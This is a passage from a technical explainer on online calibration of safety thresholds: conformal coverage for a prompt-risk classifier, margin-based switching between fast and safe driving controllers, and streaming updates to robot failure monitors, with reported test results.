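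The method did much better in tests than its bound suggests. Skalse and colleagues used it with a classifier that sorts prompts for language models into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. They had trained the classifier on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 59 per cent on prompts reworded to evade it. On the reworded prompts, with β = 0.75, OCPQ's coverage was 78 per cent with eight candidate thresholds and 72 per cent with 64. Using 64 thresholds instead of eight reduced the average set from 5.75 to 2.99 categories.

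OCPQ used about 5 per cent of the right answers, while adaptive conformal inference used all of them. For the same coverage, OCPQ's sets were only somewhat larger. However, its proof assumes that the adversary fixes all the inputs in advance and can't respond to the robot's choices.

### Using the threshold to slow down

Huang and colleagues use the moving threshold to choose between a fast controller and a safe one. In a simulated highway test, a model predicts how close the nearest car will be three steps later, with higher values meaning more danger. Quantile tracking sets a margin based on how wrong these predictions have recently been. If the prediction plus the margin passes a limit, the safe controller drives. Otherwise, the fast one does.

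Both controllers were trained at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, and then the maximum speed was raised. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. The table gives averages over 500 runs. The "learned" controller received the margin as an input during training and had to learn how to use it.

| Controller | Seconds before the run ended, 20–30 m/s | 20–40 m/s | 20–50 m/s | Average speed at 20–50 m/s |
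|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 33.6 | 19.4 | 13.3 | 36.0 m/s |
| Learned | 32.2 | 25.0 | 20.1 | 34.0 m/s |
| Switching | 38.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 | 25.3 m/s |

The switching car lasted longer partly because it drove more slowly. But in a separate comparison at equal collision rates, it was faster than cars that switched without the margin or used other measures of uncertainty. Huang and colleagues suggest that the learned controller did worse because it was trained only with small margins.

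They also tested a four-legged robot that loses track of its position if it moves too fast. Switching reduced its tracking error but usually made it slower. The test had three repetitions of each of three routes, so it is only a demonstration.

The guarantee for a robot that recalibrates while it works requires a fallback that eventually brings the error rate below the target. A planner can fall back on a set containing every option, which always includes the correct one, and ask a person to choose. This works as long as the person is there and answers correctly. A car in dense traffic may not have such a fallback.

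### Failure monitors that keep learning

KnowNo-style planners such as *CoFineLLM* don't yet seem to recalibrate online, but work on failure monitors is more advanced. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) updates a monitor after every run of a vision-language-action model, using only whether the run succeeded.

Their threshold moves only after successful runs, because only those can produce a false alarm. If M is the highest failure score in a successful run, the update is

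τ ← τ + η(1 − ε) if M > τ, and τ ← τ − ηε otherwise.

With η = 0.05, the false-alarm rate is within 21/S of its target after S successful runs, or about two percentage points after 1,000. When Jadhav and colleagues instead updated the threshold after every run, correct alarms in failed runs raised it as if they were false alarms. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.5 per cent, but the monitor caught only 29 per cent of failures, compared with 94 per cent when the threshold was updated only after successful runs.

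In simulation, they changed the lighting, objects, camera position or wear on the robot without signalling the change to the monitor. With a 10 per cent target, the new monitor's false-alarm rate averaged 8 to 9 per cent in each group of tests, while SAFE's fixed threshold gave rates of 8 to 23 per cent. But when lighting and objects changed together, the new monitor's rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent. The policy failed in roughly half to three quarters of those runs, so each block of 60 had only about 13 to 33 successes for the monitor to learn from.

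Moving a threshold can't improve the monitor's scores, so Jadhav and colleagues also refit the last layer of its network after each run. They replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, in which the task and the policy version changed without warning. After the change, the monitor's average AUROC was 0.656 with updates and 0.536 without them. Before the change, the updated monitor did slightly worse, at 0.56 compared with 0.62. Each real test had only five calibration runs, too few to set a 10 per cent threshold, so the false-alarm results come only from simulation.

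These monitors raised alarms but did not stop the robot. If an alarm did stop it, nobody would find out whether the run would have succeeded, so the monitor would lose the feedback needed to identify false alarms. To keep updating the monitor, its owner would have to let some runs continue after an alarm, which is safe only where a failure does little harm.
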